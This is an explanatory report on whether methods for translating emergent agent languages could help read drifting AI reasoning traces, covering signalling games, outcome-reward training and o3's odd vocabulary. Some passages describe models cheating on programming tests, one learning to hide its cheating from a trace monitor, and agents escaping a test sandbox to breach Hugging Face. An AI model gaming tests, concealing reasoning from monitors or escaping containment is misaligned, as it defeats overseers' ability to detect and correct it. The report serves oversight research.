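# What earlier attempts to translate emergent agent languages teach about drifting reasoning traces

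## Invented agent languages and written reasoning

An emergent language is a signalling system that artificial agents develop, without being taught one, while they train on a shared task. Since 2016 researchers have trained neural networks to produce such languages, mostly in small guessing games. Some have also worked out what the messages mean, by matching symbols to objects, comparing the beliefs that messages produce, or using machine translation techniques.

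Those methods may now have a second use. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write out a long passage of reasoning before they answer. AI companies check this reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, for misbehaviour, usually with another model. In some recent models, the wording has begun to drift from ordinary language. If it drifts far enough, whoever reads it will need something like a translator, and the work on emergent languages is the nearest thing to a precedent.

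### A game about a giraffe

In a referential game, a sender describes a target and a receiver must pick it out from distractors. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical version with photographs, in which both players are neural networks. The sender might get a picture of a giraffe. It emits six symbols, each from a stock of 64, and then an end marker. The receiver gets those symbols and ten photographs, including the one the sender saw, and picks one. Both score if the pick is right. In the easy version, the nine distractors are random photographs, such as one of a fire hydrant. In harder versions, they show other animals or other giraffes.

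The symbols are identified only by number. In the version where all ten pictures share a category, one trained sender described a herd of grazing sheep as symbol 55 followed by symbol 53 five times, and two men playing a video game as symbol 44 followed by the same five 53s. Although these messages look like noise, trained receivers found the target among ten pictures 71 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the distractors, compared with about 14 percent for untrained pairs.

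Levy and colleagues trained both networks on a graded score that rises as the receiver rates the true picture above the others, rather than on a point per correct guess. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) used the simpler scoring in a game with two images and a single symbol. Both players received 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, with no other supervision. The two scoring methods create the same incentive.

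### How a symbol gets a use

It is not obvious why this should work, because the sender's symbols are arbitrary at the start and the receiver has no reason to act on them. The philosopher David Lewis framed the problem in 1969, and Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, uses only urns and coloured balls to show how blind trial and error can solve it.

Take two states of the world, two signals and two acts, with one right act for each state. The sender keeps an urn for each state, holding one ball for each signal. The receiver keeps an urn for each signal, holding one ball for each act. A coin flip picks the state. The sender draws a ball from that state's urn and sends the signal it stands for. The receiver draws from that signal's urn and does the act. If the act is right, each player puts the ball back with another like it. If it is wrong, the urns stay as they were. At every turn, then,

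P(signal *m* in state *s*) = balls for *m* in urn *s* ÷ all balls in urn *s*

and the receiver's choice of act follows the same rule.

Suppose that in the first round the state is A, the sender happens to use signal 1, and the receiver happens to choose act A. This success raises the sender's chance of using signal 1 in state A from 1/2 to 2/3, and the receiver's chance of answering signal 1 with act A rises by the same amount. The next time state A comes up, the same sequence has a probability of 4/9, up from 1/4. Signal 1 is now a worse choice for state B, because the receiver tends to answer it with act A, so the sender comes to use signal 2 for state B instead. The first success was chance, but it biased the urns, and each later success biases them further. Skyrms cites a proof that in this simplest game the players reach a perfect code with probability one. Each signal then carries exactly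 one bit of information, since receiving it raises the probability of its state from 1/2 to 1. Neural networks have adjustable weights instead of balls, but in the plain-payoff game their training rule also makes choices more likely after they have been rewarded.

With more states, Barrett (2006) found that learning can settle on an imperfect code that lumps several states together. A code also needs only as much detail as the task requires. One type of sender built by Lazaridou and colleagues could use 100 symbols to describe photographs of 463 kinds of object. It used only two, which roughly meant "living" and "not living", and the sender and receiver still won 99 percent of their games.

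The task does not determine which signal means what, because the players would earn the same payoff if both swapped the two signals. A translator therefore has to work out the meanings from how the players use the signals. Two training runs that differ only in their seed, the random starting point, can end in different languages, and a dictionary for one may be useless for the other.

A translator also can't assume that each part of a message has a meaning of its own. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, gives the example of a professor who wears a dress or a suit, in red or blue, with one signal for the garment and one for the colour. In the standard models, the receiver learns what to do with the pair of signals, and if it loses one, it also loses the information in the other, even though an onlooker would say that one of them means "red". Freeborn had to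 build a different kind of receiver, which learns from each part, before the signal for "red" could carry that meaning on its own.

### How outcome reward trains a reasoning trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and computes each token by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out that a transformer can return a result from high in the stack to the bottom only as a written token. Any long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text. Because the model uses the trace as working memory, there is more reason to read it than if it were commentary added for the user.

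The Chinese company DeepSeek described the training in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model R1-Zero got a question in mathematics, coding or logic, with an instruction to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. For each question the model produced 16 attempts. A program checked each final answer, or ran the code against tests, and gave a reward for being correct. A further reward, with equal weight, went to using the tags properly. Each attempt then got a score relative to its group:

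advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If all 16 attempts use the tags and 4 are right, the right ones score about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, including the reasoning in them. Over the run, R1-Zero's accuracy on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

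This is outcome reward, which depends on whether the final answer is right, not on how the reasoning is worded. The tags fix where the reasoning goes but not what it contains. A lucid trace and a garbled one earn the same reward if they end in the same answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues describe the procedure as a search for traces that make a rewarded answer likely. This closely parallels the urns, since a phrase that happened to precede success gets reinforced whether or not a human would have used it that way.

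Unlike the urns, a language model has already trained on a vast amount of human text, so the traces most useful to it at first are probably in human language, and those get reinforced. Korbak and colleagues call this a "natural language prior" and think it explains why people can read traces at all. DeepSeek's recipe also had a small penalty for straying from a reference copy of the model, but the company replaced the reference with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty did not tie the model to its starting point. R1-Zero came to mix English and Chinese within single traces.

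### Why monitors read it

A monitor is a person or model that reads a system's reasoning or actions to spot misbehaviour. Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor a frontier OpenAI model that had discovered two ways of cheating on programming tasks during training. The model either quit the program before all the tests had run or raised an error that caused the tests to be skipped. GPT-4o caught 60 percent of these cheats when it read only the model's actions and outputs. It caught 95 percent when it also read the reasoning, although it was a weaker model than the one it was monitoring.

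Trace monitoring has since become more important. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody was running a trace monitor on those tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is generous because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight from the incident. The company now requires trace monitoring for all training and evaluation in which its stronger models use tools. A week later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra announced monitoring of all tool-using deployment of that model, and also reported that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

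On a smaller scale, Baker and colleagues tried rewarding a model for traces that looked good to the monitor. With enough training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its traces.

Translation would fix only part of this. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish several ways trace monitoring can fail. The model may reason without writing its reasoning down, write in a form that people can't follow, or write clear text that does not reflect how it reached its answer. A translator helps with unreadable text, but it can only turn a clear but misleading trace into another misleading text.

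### Three objects that are easy to confuse

Talk of AI systems "inventing their own language" runs together three things that call for different tools.

The giraffe game produces **codes invented from nothing**. No symbol had a meaning before training, so a translator can learn only from how the symbols are used. *Matching symbols to known features of the world* and *Machine translation with and without paired text* concern such codes. *Testing whether the message does any work* also begins with them, but its question applies equally to a reasoning trace.

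**Human language that has drifted** consists of words that had ordinary meanings until training shortened some of them, shifted their meanings or gave them new uses. One agent in the Hugging Face incident wrote: "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." A reader can understand most of this message. *How reasoning text drifts from ordinary language* and *Agents that began with human language and drifted* cover this case, which currently matters most for monitors.

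**Messages made of vectors.** Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, trained agents that passed each other lists of real numbers, which they called "neuralese". In one task, the agents had to get two cars across a junction when neither could see the other. Neuralese is a mixed case, because it consists of vectors but is also a code the agents invented from nothing. The section *Translating by the beliefs a message produces* covers the paper's method. The section *Reading hidden vectors when reasoning is not written down* covers a single model that reasons in vectors internally. Research models of that kind exist, but Davies and Bearman know of no frontier model confirmed to work this way.

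### What separates the games from the traces

The old methods grew up under laboratory conditions. The table sets the giraffe game beside a reasoning model, with DeepSeek's R1-Zero supplying the numbers.

| | Referential game | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| What a message can be about | One of about 118,000 photographs, each with five human captions | Any step of a proof, program or plan |
| Length | Six symbols | Up to 65,536 tokens for an attempt |
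| Who reads it | A separate receiver | The model that wrote it |
| Cost of another run | About a day on a machine with four graphics processors | 10,400 training steps, with 512 attempts in each |
| Starting point | Symbols without meaning | Human language |

The list of photographs probably matters most, because it lets a researcher tabulate which message goes with which picture. This link between a message and the state of the world it is about is the language's grounding. There is no such list for a line in a reasoning trace about whether to abandon an approach, since the line refers to a plan that may exist nowhere outside the model. Some tasks do provide part of the grounding. A coding agent's trace, for example, comes with a record of the files it opened and the commands it ran.

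The missing receiver cuts both ways. In the game, whatever the receiver knows about which picture is the target has to arrive in the message. A reasoning model continuing its own trace still has the question and its earlier internal calculations to hand, so the text can leave out a great deal, as notes to oneself do. On the other hand, the developer can edit a trace, let the model carry on from the altered version, and see what changes. (The players are not always fully separate in the games either. Levy and colleagues gave sender and receiver the same image-processing layers.)

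Levy and colleagues' game was cheap to rerun, so they trained every version from five seeds and checked whether a finding held across the seeds. Few people could afford to do that with a frontier reasoning model.

A reasoning trace in drifted English is clearly easier to translate than an invented language in only one respect, which is that the reader already knows what most of the words mean. No one who studied the giraffe game had that help. But this familiarity is also a danger, because the reader may not notice when a word has changed its meaning, whereas an invented symbol such as symbol 53 is obviously unknown.

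So a good score in a game is little evidence by itself that a method would work on a trace. For example, the method of Andreas and colleagues requires the probability of each state of the world, the probability that the agent sends each message in each state, and transcripts of humans playing the same game. A company with a reasoning model can sample as many traces as it can pay for, but it would struggle even to list the states. We should therefore ask what must be known or available for each method to work before asking how well it scored.

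## How reasoning text drifts from ordinary language

During training, a model's wording or word meanings can move away from ordinary human use. This language drift takes several forms in today's reasoning models. A bilingual reader could translate a few drifted traces without other help, but it isn't clear that others have a meaning to recover.

### Switching between human languages

Anyone who knows both English and Chinese can follow R1-Zero's mixture of the two. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) are unsure whether mixing counts as drift, because bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence.

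Later models also mix languages in their reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that non-Latin scripts made up 0.55 percent of the reasoning tokens of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, compared with 0.016 percent for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context as substitutes for English ones.

Sometimes a model gives up the language of the question altogether. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) calls this cross-lingual collapse. The experimenters took GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths problems, translated it into five languages, and trained small models on each version with DeepSeek's method. These are some of the results for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-1.5B:

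| Model and language of the questions | Words in that language, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Ukrainian | 82.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 70.9% |
| Llama, Thai | 94.2% → 84.1% | 58.3% → 74.6% |
| Qwen, Ukrainian | 98.8% → 99.3% | 34.8% → 39.7% |
| Qwen, Thai | 87.2% → 8.3% | 36.6% → 68.3% |

Llama switched from reasoning in Ukrainian to reasoning in English between about the 100th and the 250th training step. On a sample problem, it reasoned in Ukrainian at step 100 and got the answer wrong, then reasoned in English at step 200 and got it right. As the model tries out solutions, some attempts switch to English. Those succeed more often because English is the model's strongest language, so outcome reward makes English more likely in later attempts.

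Harder problems strengthen the effect. Qwen kept 94 percent of its Korean after 2,000 steps on the grade-school problems. When the experimenters mixed in harder ones, that share fell to 14.5 percent, and accuracy on a tougher test rose from 27 to 47 percent. (Some of that gain presumably came from practising on harder problems, whatever the language.)

A model can gain accuracy without giving up the language. Llama gained 16 points in Thai while still writing mostly Thai, nearly as much as it gained by abandoning Ukrainian. It also isn't obvious in advance which language a model will drop, since Qwen kept Ukrainian and dropped Thai.

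This kind of collapse would be convenient for an English-speaking monitor. But it shows that a reward that doesn't depend on wording can still reinforce a particular way of writing if it leads to more correct answers.

### Familiar words in unfamiliar uses

The traces of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, are harder to understand. They are full of ordinary English words such as "disclaim", "illusions", "craft", "vantage" and "marinade", in places where no English speaker would put them. Companies rarely show users raw traces, but Apollo has had access to OpenAI's. Bronson Schoen, a researcher at Apollo who has probably read as much of this text as anyone, went through an example in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an August 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The model was about to fill in a survey on how it liked to work, and wrote: "Let's inspect vantage of conversation,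 myself as ChatGPT, with tools." A little later, it wrote "makes illusions, could include Python environment" in a list of upgrades it might ask for.

"Craft" is the easiest of these words to interpret. It tends to appear when the model is about to stop reasoning and write its answer, as in "let's craft". "Myself" may refer to the model as it reasons, as opposed to "ChatGPT", which talks to the user, although other readers of the traces think it often just means "I". "Illusions" is much harder to interpret. Sometimes it is close to its English sense, as when the model writes about giving the illusion of passing a test, but at other times "disclaim illusions" appears with no context to explain it.

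Schoen estimates that words like these make sense about a third of the time, based on an impression from reading rather than a count. Schoen also points out that the estimate is biased, because the uses people can understand are the ones closest to English. Some of the other two thirds might mean something that no reader has recognised.

Apollo first tried to write a dictionary with one meaning for each odd word. This proved very difficult because the meanings depend heavily on context. The meanings also change during training. Early on, "watchers" and "scoreboard" mostly referred to something inside the task, such as the program that checks an answer. Later they increasingly referred to someone outside the task who was judging the model. A dictionary compiled from an early version of the model would therefore be wrong about whether a later version is reasoning about being watched, which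 matters a great deal for monitoring.

At the start of training, the odd words were about as common as in web text from 2017. By the end, when o3 answered graduate-level science questions, it used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as the word appears in that web text. Apollo found the odd words more often in those answers than in its tests for deception, which counts against the idea that they are a code for hiding something.

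To test whether o3 could translate its own unusual wording, an experimenter gave it the phrase "marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage purposely Myself disclaim", made entirely of words it often uses in its reasoning, and told it to think until it had worked out the meaning. o3 tried ciphers, anagrams and synonyms, then got stuck repeating a longer version of the phrase 14 times. It never mentioned that it writes this way itself. The result rules out the easiest method of translation, which is to ask the model, but it doesn't prove that the words do nothing when o3 produces them in its own reasoning, where it has a problem to solve and earlier calculations to draw on.

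### Missing words and faulty hosts

Some traces from GPT-5, o3's successor, have missing words. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found while testing GPT-5. The fragment includes "But forging above", followed by a stray pair of quotation marks, then "Ear illusions." and, soon after, "Now final code steps:". According to Schoen, models from GPT-5 onwards often put a blank and quotation marks where the last word of a sentence should be. A missing word is harder to interpret than a puzzling one in o3's traces, because the reader can only guess it from the surrounding text, which may also be unclear.

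Mild drift appears in the text that models write for users. People have nicknamed the style of Anthropic's Claude models "Claudish", and Sullivan and Koller give an example from an automatic Claudish-to-English translator, which turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge." The original is just jargon, and any programmer could write the plain version.

It makes sense to check that a model was running properly before translating its traces. A 2025 survey by Jose reported gibberish in traces from several models, including R1, the finished model that DeepSeek built after R1-Zero. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 test with the same code but with a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. In the original test, 29.4 percent of traces scored above 7, while none scored above 5 in the repeat. R1 also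 answered more questions correctly. Most likely, the first host had set the model up badly, and some of what looked like a strange dialect was a technical fault. An outside host's mistake can't explain the o3 traces, because they came from OpenAI.

### What the training permits

Sullivan and Koller use three theorems and an experiment to try to establish when drift happens. They compare two kinds of training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR) rewards the model for outcomes that a program can check. Supervised training teaches the model to reproduce worked solutions, including their wording.

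They need a definition of drift first. For any question, imagine every trace and answer that a person might write, each with its probability. A language model also gives each of these a probability. Drift is the average gap between the two sets of probabilities, in a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

drift = average over questions *x* of the sum over all *z* and *y* of P_human(*z*, *y* | *x*) × ln [P_human(*z*, *y* | *x*) ÷ P_model(*z*, *y* | *x*)]

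Here *z* is a trace and *y* is an answer. If the model writes exactly as people do, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the drift is 0. Drift grows when the model gives a very low probability to things that people would write, and it is infinite if the model gives any of them zero probability. Nobody can calculate the drift, because nobody has a table of everything people might write, but the proofs only require that such a table exists.

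Outcome reward sets no limit on drift (Theorem 1). The proof uses a model that answers each question with the trace a human would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. As this model's share of a mixture with the starting model grows, drift rises without limit, but the reward never falls below its starting level because the answers only get better.

The theorem formalizes the point that outcome reward doesn't depend on wording. It applies to any sequence of models whose reward never falls, including sequences that no real training run would follow, so it doesn't establish whether ordinary training leads to drift. According to the paper, outcome reward permits drift but doesn't by itself cause it.

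Theorem 2 shows that supervised training limits how far a model can drift from human text, provided the model stays at least as close to a fixed set of examples as it began. But the limit could be enormous, since it depends on how much less likely some piece of human text is in the examples than in human writing generally. Supervised training also passes on any drift already in the examples. If a company trains a new model on the traces of an old one, and the old one writes "disclaim illusions", the new model will learn to write it too.

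Theorem 3 implies that, for any cap on drift, a looser cap would allow a higher reward, so the best possible reward can be approached only as drift goes to infinity. The paper suggests that developers therefore can't make traces easier to monitor without harming performance, at least at the frontier.

The definition is flawed because it covers answers as well as traces. Suppose people get a certain question right 90 percent of the time, and a model writes both right and wrong solutions exactly as people do but is right more often. If the model errs once in a hundred attempts, its drift is about 0.14. If it errs once in a million, its drift is about 1.06, and if it never errs, its drift is infinite. Yet a person could have written every one of its traces. A model that imitates people half the time and produces gibberish the other half has a drift of only about 0.69, because it still gives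 plenty of probability to human text. So a model that writes only clear English can score as further from human language than one that writes gibberish half the time.

Sullivan and Koller concede that the drift in Theorem 3 can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that it is still drift. On a problem that most people get wrong, the typical human trace contains a mistake. If a model kept such traces but gave right answers, it would be pairing incorrect reasoning with correct conclusions, so the traces would no longer have their ordinary meaning. This is true, but the model could instead write correct reasoning in plain English. That reasoning would be new and would count as drift under the definition, but a monitor could easily read it.

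Theorem 3 therefore doesn't prove that legible reasoning must reduce performance. It also doesn't show how much a given cap would reduce reward in practice, which the authors acknowledge, and they ran no experiment on it. Other work provides some evidence of a real loss. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, an extra reward for staying in Ukrainian almost entirely prevented the collapse, but accuracy rose less than without it. DeepSeek reported a similar small loss from rewarding consistent language. Both results are about which human language a model uses, so they are little evidence of how much keeping a word like "illusions" to its dictionary meaning would lower performance.

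### What the experiment measured

If outcome reward only permits drift, something else must cause it. Sullivan and Koller hypothesize that drift is a side effect of learning something new. Earlier research suggests that reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to the starting model. If that model can already do the task, training only has to bring out the ability, so the wording doesn't need to change much. Otherwise, training has to find new behaviour, which may include new ways of writing.

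They tested this on GSM8K with three small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. All three were base models, which have only learned to continue text. They trained each model with two methods, using five seeds per method, for a total of 30 runs. The models were weak enough that an easy task could stand in for a hard one.

They examined the models' errors before training to see which models already had the ability. The untrained models tended to answer the question and then invent more questions and answers, and only the last answer counted. Qwen's first or last answer was right in 61 percent of cases, but its last answer was right in only 20 percent. After RL it scored 79 percent, so about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma could hardly do the problems before training and had to learn how.

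Nobody can calculate drift directly, so the authors measured legibility. They cut each trace off at ten points, from 0 to 90 percent of its length. Three small chat models read each piece without seeing the question and guessed which answer the writer eventually gave. A guess counted if it matched the writer's answer, even when that answer was wrong. The authors subtracted the score for supervised traces from the score for RL traces at each cut-off point and added up the differences. The total is not a percentage, and a negative number means the RL traces were harder to follow. The authors then repeated the test with readers from the same family as the writer, trained by the same method from different seeds.

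| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training (first or last answer right) | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after RL | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to outside readers, RL minus supervised | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| The same, with accuracy matched | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Legibility to runs with other seeds, RL minus supervised | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
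| The same, with accuracy matched | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

The pattern fits the hypothesis. RL made the traces less legible in the two models that had to learn the task, and made almost no difference in the one that didn't. The pattern also held between versions with similar accuracy, so it isn't just that weaker models write worse. The traces also affected the answers. Replacing a Llama trace with one of similar length from another problem lowered the probability of the original answer by about 0.6 to 0.7.

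The printed examples are clumsy, but a person can read all of them. In one problem, a man takes his new dog to a groomer who charges $100, less a 30 percent discount. After RL, Llama wrote that "The total cost of the dog is $100", although the price is for the grooming. In another, where someone has 2 fewer jewels than a friend with 25, it wrote "2 - 25 = 23". Sullivan and Koller treat the dog example as a change in what words refer to, but it could just as well be a mistake by a very small model. Either way, the drift is much milder than in "Ear illusions", and Sullivan and Koller say their models never got that bad.

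The readers were also very small models, with between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. A model of that size may be confused by "2 - 25 = 23", where a person would see at once that the subtraction is backwards. The test also depends on where the decisive calculation appears in a trace, as well as on the wording. If the calculation is in the last line, a reader that sees only the first 90 percent of the trace will miss it, however good the English is. The test included no human readers and no models of the kind that companies use as monitors.

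The hypothesis about new tasks rests on comparing Qwen with two other models on a single dataset. Qwen differs from those two in many ways besides its prior familiarity with the task.

Sullivan and Koller conclude that runs with different seeds drift in different directions, much as in the guessing games, and that a model may be unable to monitor even another trained on the same data. Their comparison of supervised and RL runs somewhat exaggerates this. The supervised runs could interpret each other's reasoning, but they had all learned to copy the same worked solutions, whereas the RL runs shared only the problems. And Qwen's RL runs interpreted each other's reasoning much better than its supervised runs did. Still, a company that wanted to use one training run to interpret another's reasoning would have to check that it could.

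### Why the wording moves

The oldest guess is that reasoning text drifts because models compress it. Long traces cost money, so developers often penalise length, and a model might respond by packing more meaning into fewer tokens. A translator would then have to expand the shorthand, which should be feasible if it is consistent. Some traces do look like shorthand. DeepSeek's V3.2, for example, was trained with a length penalty and starts to drop verbs and spaces as its reasoning gets longer.

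But the shorthand often doesn't save tokens. In one puzzle about animals, V3.2 shortened "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens where the full word takes one. A 92-token passage in its shorthand would have taken 89 tokens with the words written out. The model seems to be imitating the way people take notes, including their typing errors. In one trace it wrote a Chinese phrase with a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. People often make this mistake when typing on a phonetic keyboard, which the model doesn't use.

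A small experiment with another family of models also gives evidence against compression. It measured entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the tokens are, in the reasoning of Qwen3-4B after RL and of a version tuned for ordinary chat. Packing more information into each token should raise entropy, but the RL version's was about 0.7 bits per token lower. The experimenter called this weak evidence. Text for users contains a lot of decorative variety, which raises entropy without adding much information, and RL might remove that first and compress later. These models weren't the ones with the strangest traces, either. But compression doesn't explain o3's traces well, because OpenAI's models often copy the entire question into their reasoning, and a model under severe pressure to be brief would surely drop that first.

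The odd words may instead be useless habits that training reinforced because they happened to appear in successful attempts. Meta saw signs of this when it trained a code model called CWM. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer at first, but it could increase later, when a few attempts that contained it happened to succeed. If this explains all the odd words, there is nothing to translate, and the right tool is a filter. A phrase repeated 14 times looks like this kind of habit. But Jose found that models did worse when they had to answer without the illegible parts of their traces, so some of that text may help the models answer.

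Outcome reward may not have caused the worst of this drift. Apollo later obtained traces from a version of o3 saved after its main reinforcement learning but before its safety training. These contained the odd words, with meanings that had already shifted, but far fewer of the repetitive loops such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". The loops seem to have come largely from the safety training, in which OpenAI trained the model on examples of reasoning. This surprised the people at Apollo, and it makes the most quoted passages of o3's language poor evidence of what outcome reward does by itself.

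In The Cognitive Revolution, Schoen attributes the drift mostly to the absence of any pressure toward English. The model has room to spare in its traces and falls into its own terms, and nobody corrects it. Schoen compares the result to notes on a phone, which make sense to their author and few others. On this view, many of the words have a use, but a loose one that varies with context. Schoen guesses that the odd language is much closer to noise than to a secret code, and that the model has learned to get some use out of it. Theorem 1 describes this situation. Like the theorem, Schoen's account explains why drift can happen, but not how far it goes or why "illusions" took over rather than some other word.

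If new tasks bring new language, as Sullivan and Koller suggest, drift should be worst on new tasks. The Korean results give this some support, since the collapse was much more severe on harder problems. But the model in that case fell back on English, which it already knew best, rather than inventing new language. If the explanation is right about frontier models, translation would be harder, because a model that has found a really new way of solving a problem may be using a word for something that has no name in English, and a dictionary of existing meanings wouldn't help.

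More than one of these explanations could apply to a single trace. It would be useful to know how much of the odd wording each one accounts for, because a translator that assigns a meaning to every odd word will produce fluent but wrong translations of words that are only habits and carry no meaning.

### The argument over Claude

Claude's traces, unlike o3's, read like ordinary, rather polite English. People who study traces disagree about what this shows.

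One camp, which includes Schoen, suspects that Anthropic's training has pushed the reasoning toward pleasant English, on purpose or by accident. There is some basis for this. Anthropic has said that it trained directly on the traces of its models before Claude 4.5, and that later models started out by learning from the traces of earlier ones. In several recent models, the system that assigned rewards was also mistakenly shown the trace in some fraction of cases. By contrast, R1-Zero, which had no supervised start, mixed languages in its reasoning. This camp therefore thinks that traces drift by default, and that clean traces are a sign that something has kept them from drifting.

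The other camp thinks o3 is an exception. Models from Google, xAI, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek also write reasoning much closer to English than o3's, and several of them are more capable. If drift on that scale were the default, some company with a simple training method and little interest in legibility should have reproduced it by now. In this view, the starting point matters most, because a model that begins reinforcement learning with readable traces tends to keep them. Later Claude models began with the readable traces of earlier ones. Drift would then be avoidable, perhaps without much effort.

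This second camp also complains that the theory's defenders can attribute any readable model to hidden pressure, so no observation could count against the theory. The complaint is fair, because companies seldom disclose how they treat traces in training. The o3 case is also a problem for the theory, since OpenAI did train o3 on examples of reasoning and the traces got worse. Whether pressure makes a trace more readable evidently depends on the kind of pressure.

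The disagreement matters because a trace that training has polished may leave out the cheating, as in Baker and colleagues' experiment. Schoen therefore prefers messy reasoning to beautiful reasoning, since messiness at least suggests that nobody has polished it. Schoen notes that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of cheating, Anthropic's Claude Fable was the least likely of the models to mention in its reasoning that it was cheating. We would expect this if training had polished the trace without changing the behaviour, but it isn't proof, since a model might also cheat without reasoning about it in words.

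Neither side disputes that very capable models can write readable traces, so today's performance doesn't require strange language. To find out whether training produces such language by default, a company would have to train one model several times with outcome reward alone, from starting points that differ only in how readable their traces are. The closest public experiment is Sullivan and Koller's work with Qwen. Their runs put no pressure on the trace, and outside readers could follow the resulting traces as well as the supervised ones. But the Qwen model was very small and could already solve most of the problems.

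## Matching symbols to known features of the world

The oldest and most common way to read an emergent language is to record which symbols the sender produces for which inputs, then label each symbol with the feature it appears with. If symbol 7 comes up whenever the target is an animal, it probably means "animal". The method needs a list of each input's features, and the results depend a good deal on which features the list includes.

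### Grouping objects by symbol

Lazaridou and colleagues used 20 categories, such as weapons and mammals, into which psychologists had already sorted the kinds of object in their photographs. They found the symbol that the sender used most often for each kind of object and grouped the kinds that shared a symbol. They then calculated the purity of the groups, which is the share of objects that belong to the most common category in their group. If one symbol covers five weapons and two vehicles, five of those seven objects count toward purity.

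One sender used 58 of its 100 symbols and reached a purity of 46 percent, compared with about 19 percent when the symbols were shuffled at random among the objects. The symbols were therefore related to the categories, but reading each symbol as the name of its main category would have been wrong for more than half of the objects.

The sender that used only two symbols had a purity score of about 20 percent. It could hardly have scored higher, because two groups can have at most two main categories out of 20. Yet when the researchers looked at the groups, they saw that this code had the simplest translation of all, "living" and "not living". The score didn't reflect this because the list had no category for living things.

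In another version, the sender spent half of its training learning the ordinary names of 100 kinds of object. Purity rose to 70 percent, against 33 percent by chance. The researchers then put people in the receiver's place, with new photographs that mostly showed none of the 100 objects. People saw the sender's word and two pictures, and chose the right picture 68 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. All ten people who saw the word "dolphin" chose a stretch of sea. A word can evidently lead a reader to the right picture even when its dictionary meaning is wrong, so choosing correctly is weak evidence for a translation.

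### Successful codes without separate words

A dictionary of symbols is possible only if each symbol means something by itself. Linguists call a code compositional when the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, found that agents can do very well without such a code.

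In their game, one agent sees an object with a colour, a shape and a style. Each feature has four possible values, which makes 64 objects. The other agent can't see the object but has to report two of its features, say colour and shape. It asks two questions, each a single symbol, and gets a single symbol in reply to each. The agents trained on 80 percent of the objects and learned to report those perfectly in every version of the game. They did much less well on the remaining objects:

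| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Does the answering agent remember the first round? | Success with new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

When the agents had 64 symbols each, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers together as an arbitrary code for the object. A filled red triangle could be "14, 31" or "40, 1". A new object had no code, so the agents usually failed on it.

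When the agents had three question symbols and 12 answer symbols, the second answer had no meaning apart from the first, even though there were exactly enough symbols for one per feature and one per value. Symbols acquired stable meanings only when the answering agent had four symbols and forgot the first round before the second. Even then, answer 1 meant "blue" after a question about colour and "triangle" after a question about shape. A researcher who tabulated objects and answers but left out the questions would have thought symbol 1 was ambiguous.

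### Scoring the structure of a code

Compositional codes are easier to translate, so it would help to know how compositional a code is before trying. The standard score is topographic similarity, which measures whether similar objects get similar messages. For every pair of objects, we calculate the distance between the objects and the distance between their messages. The score is the rank correlation between these two sets of distances.

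Here are three made-up languages for four objects, with their scores:

| | Tidy | Tangled | Free order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 3 | 1 3 | 1 3 |
| Red square | 1 4 | 2 4 | 4 1 |
| Blue circle | 2 3 | 1 4 | 2 3 |
| Blue square | 2 4 | 2 3 | 4 2 |
| Topographic similarity | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Positional disentanglement | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

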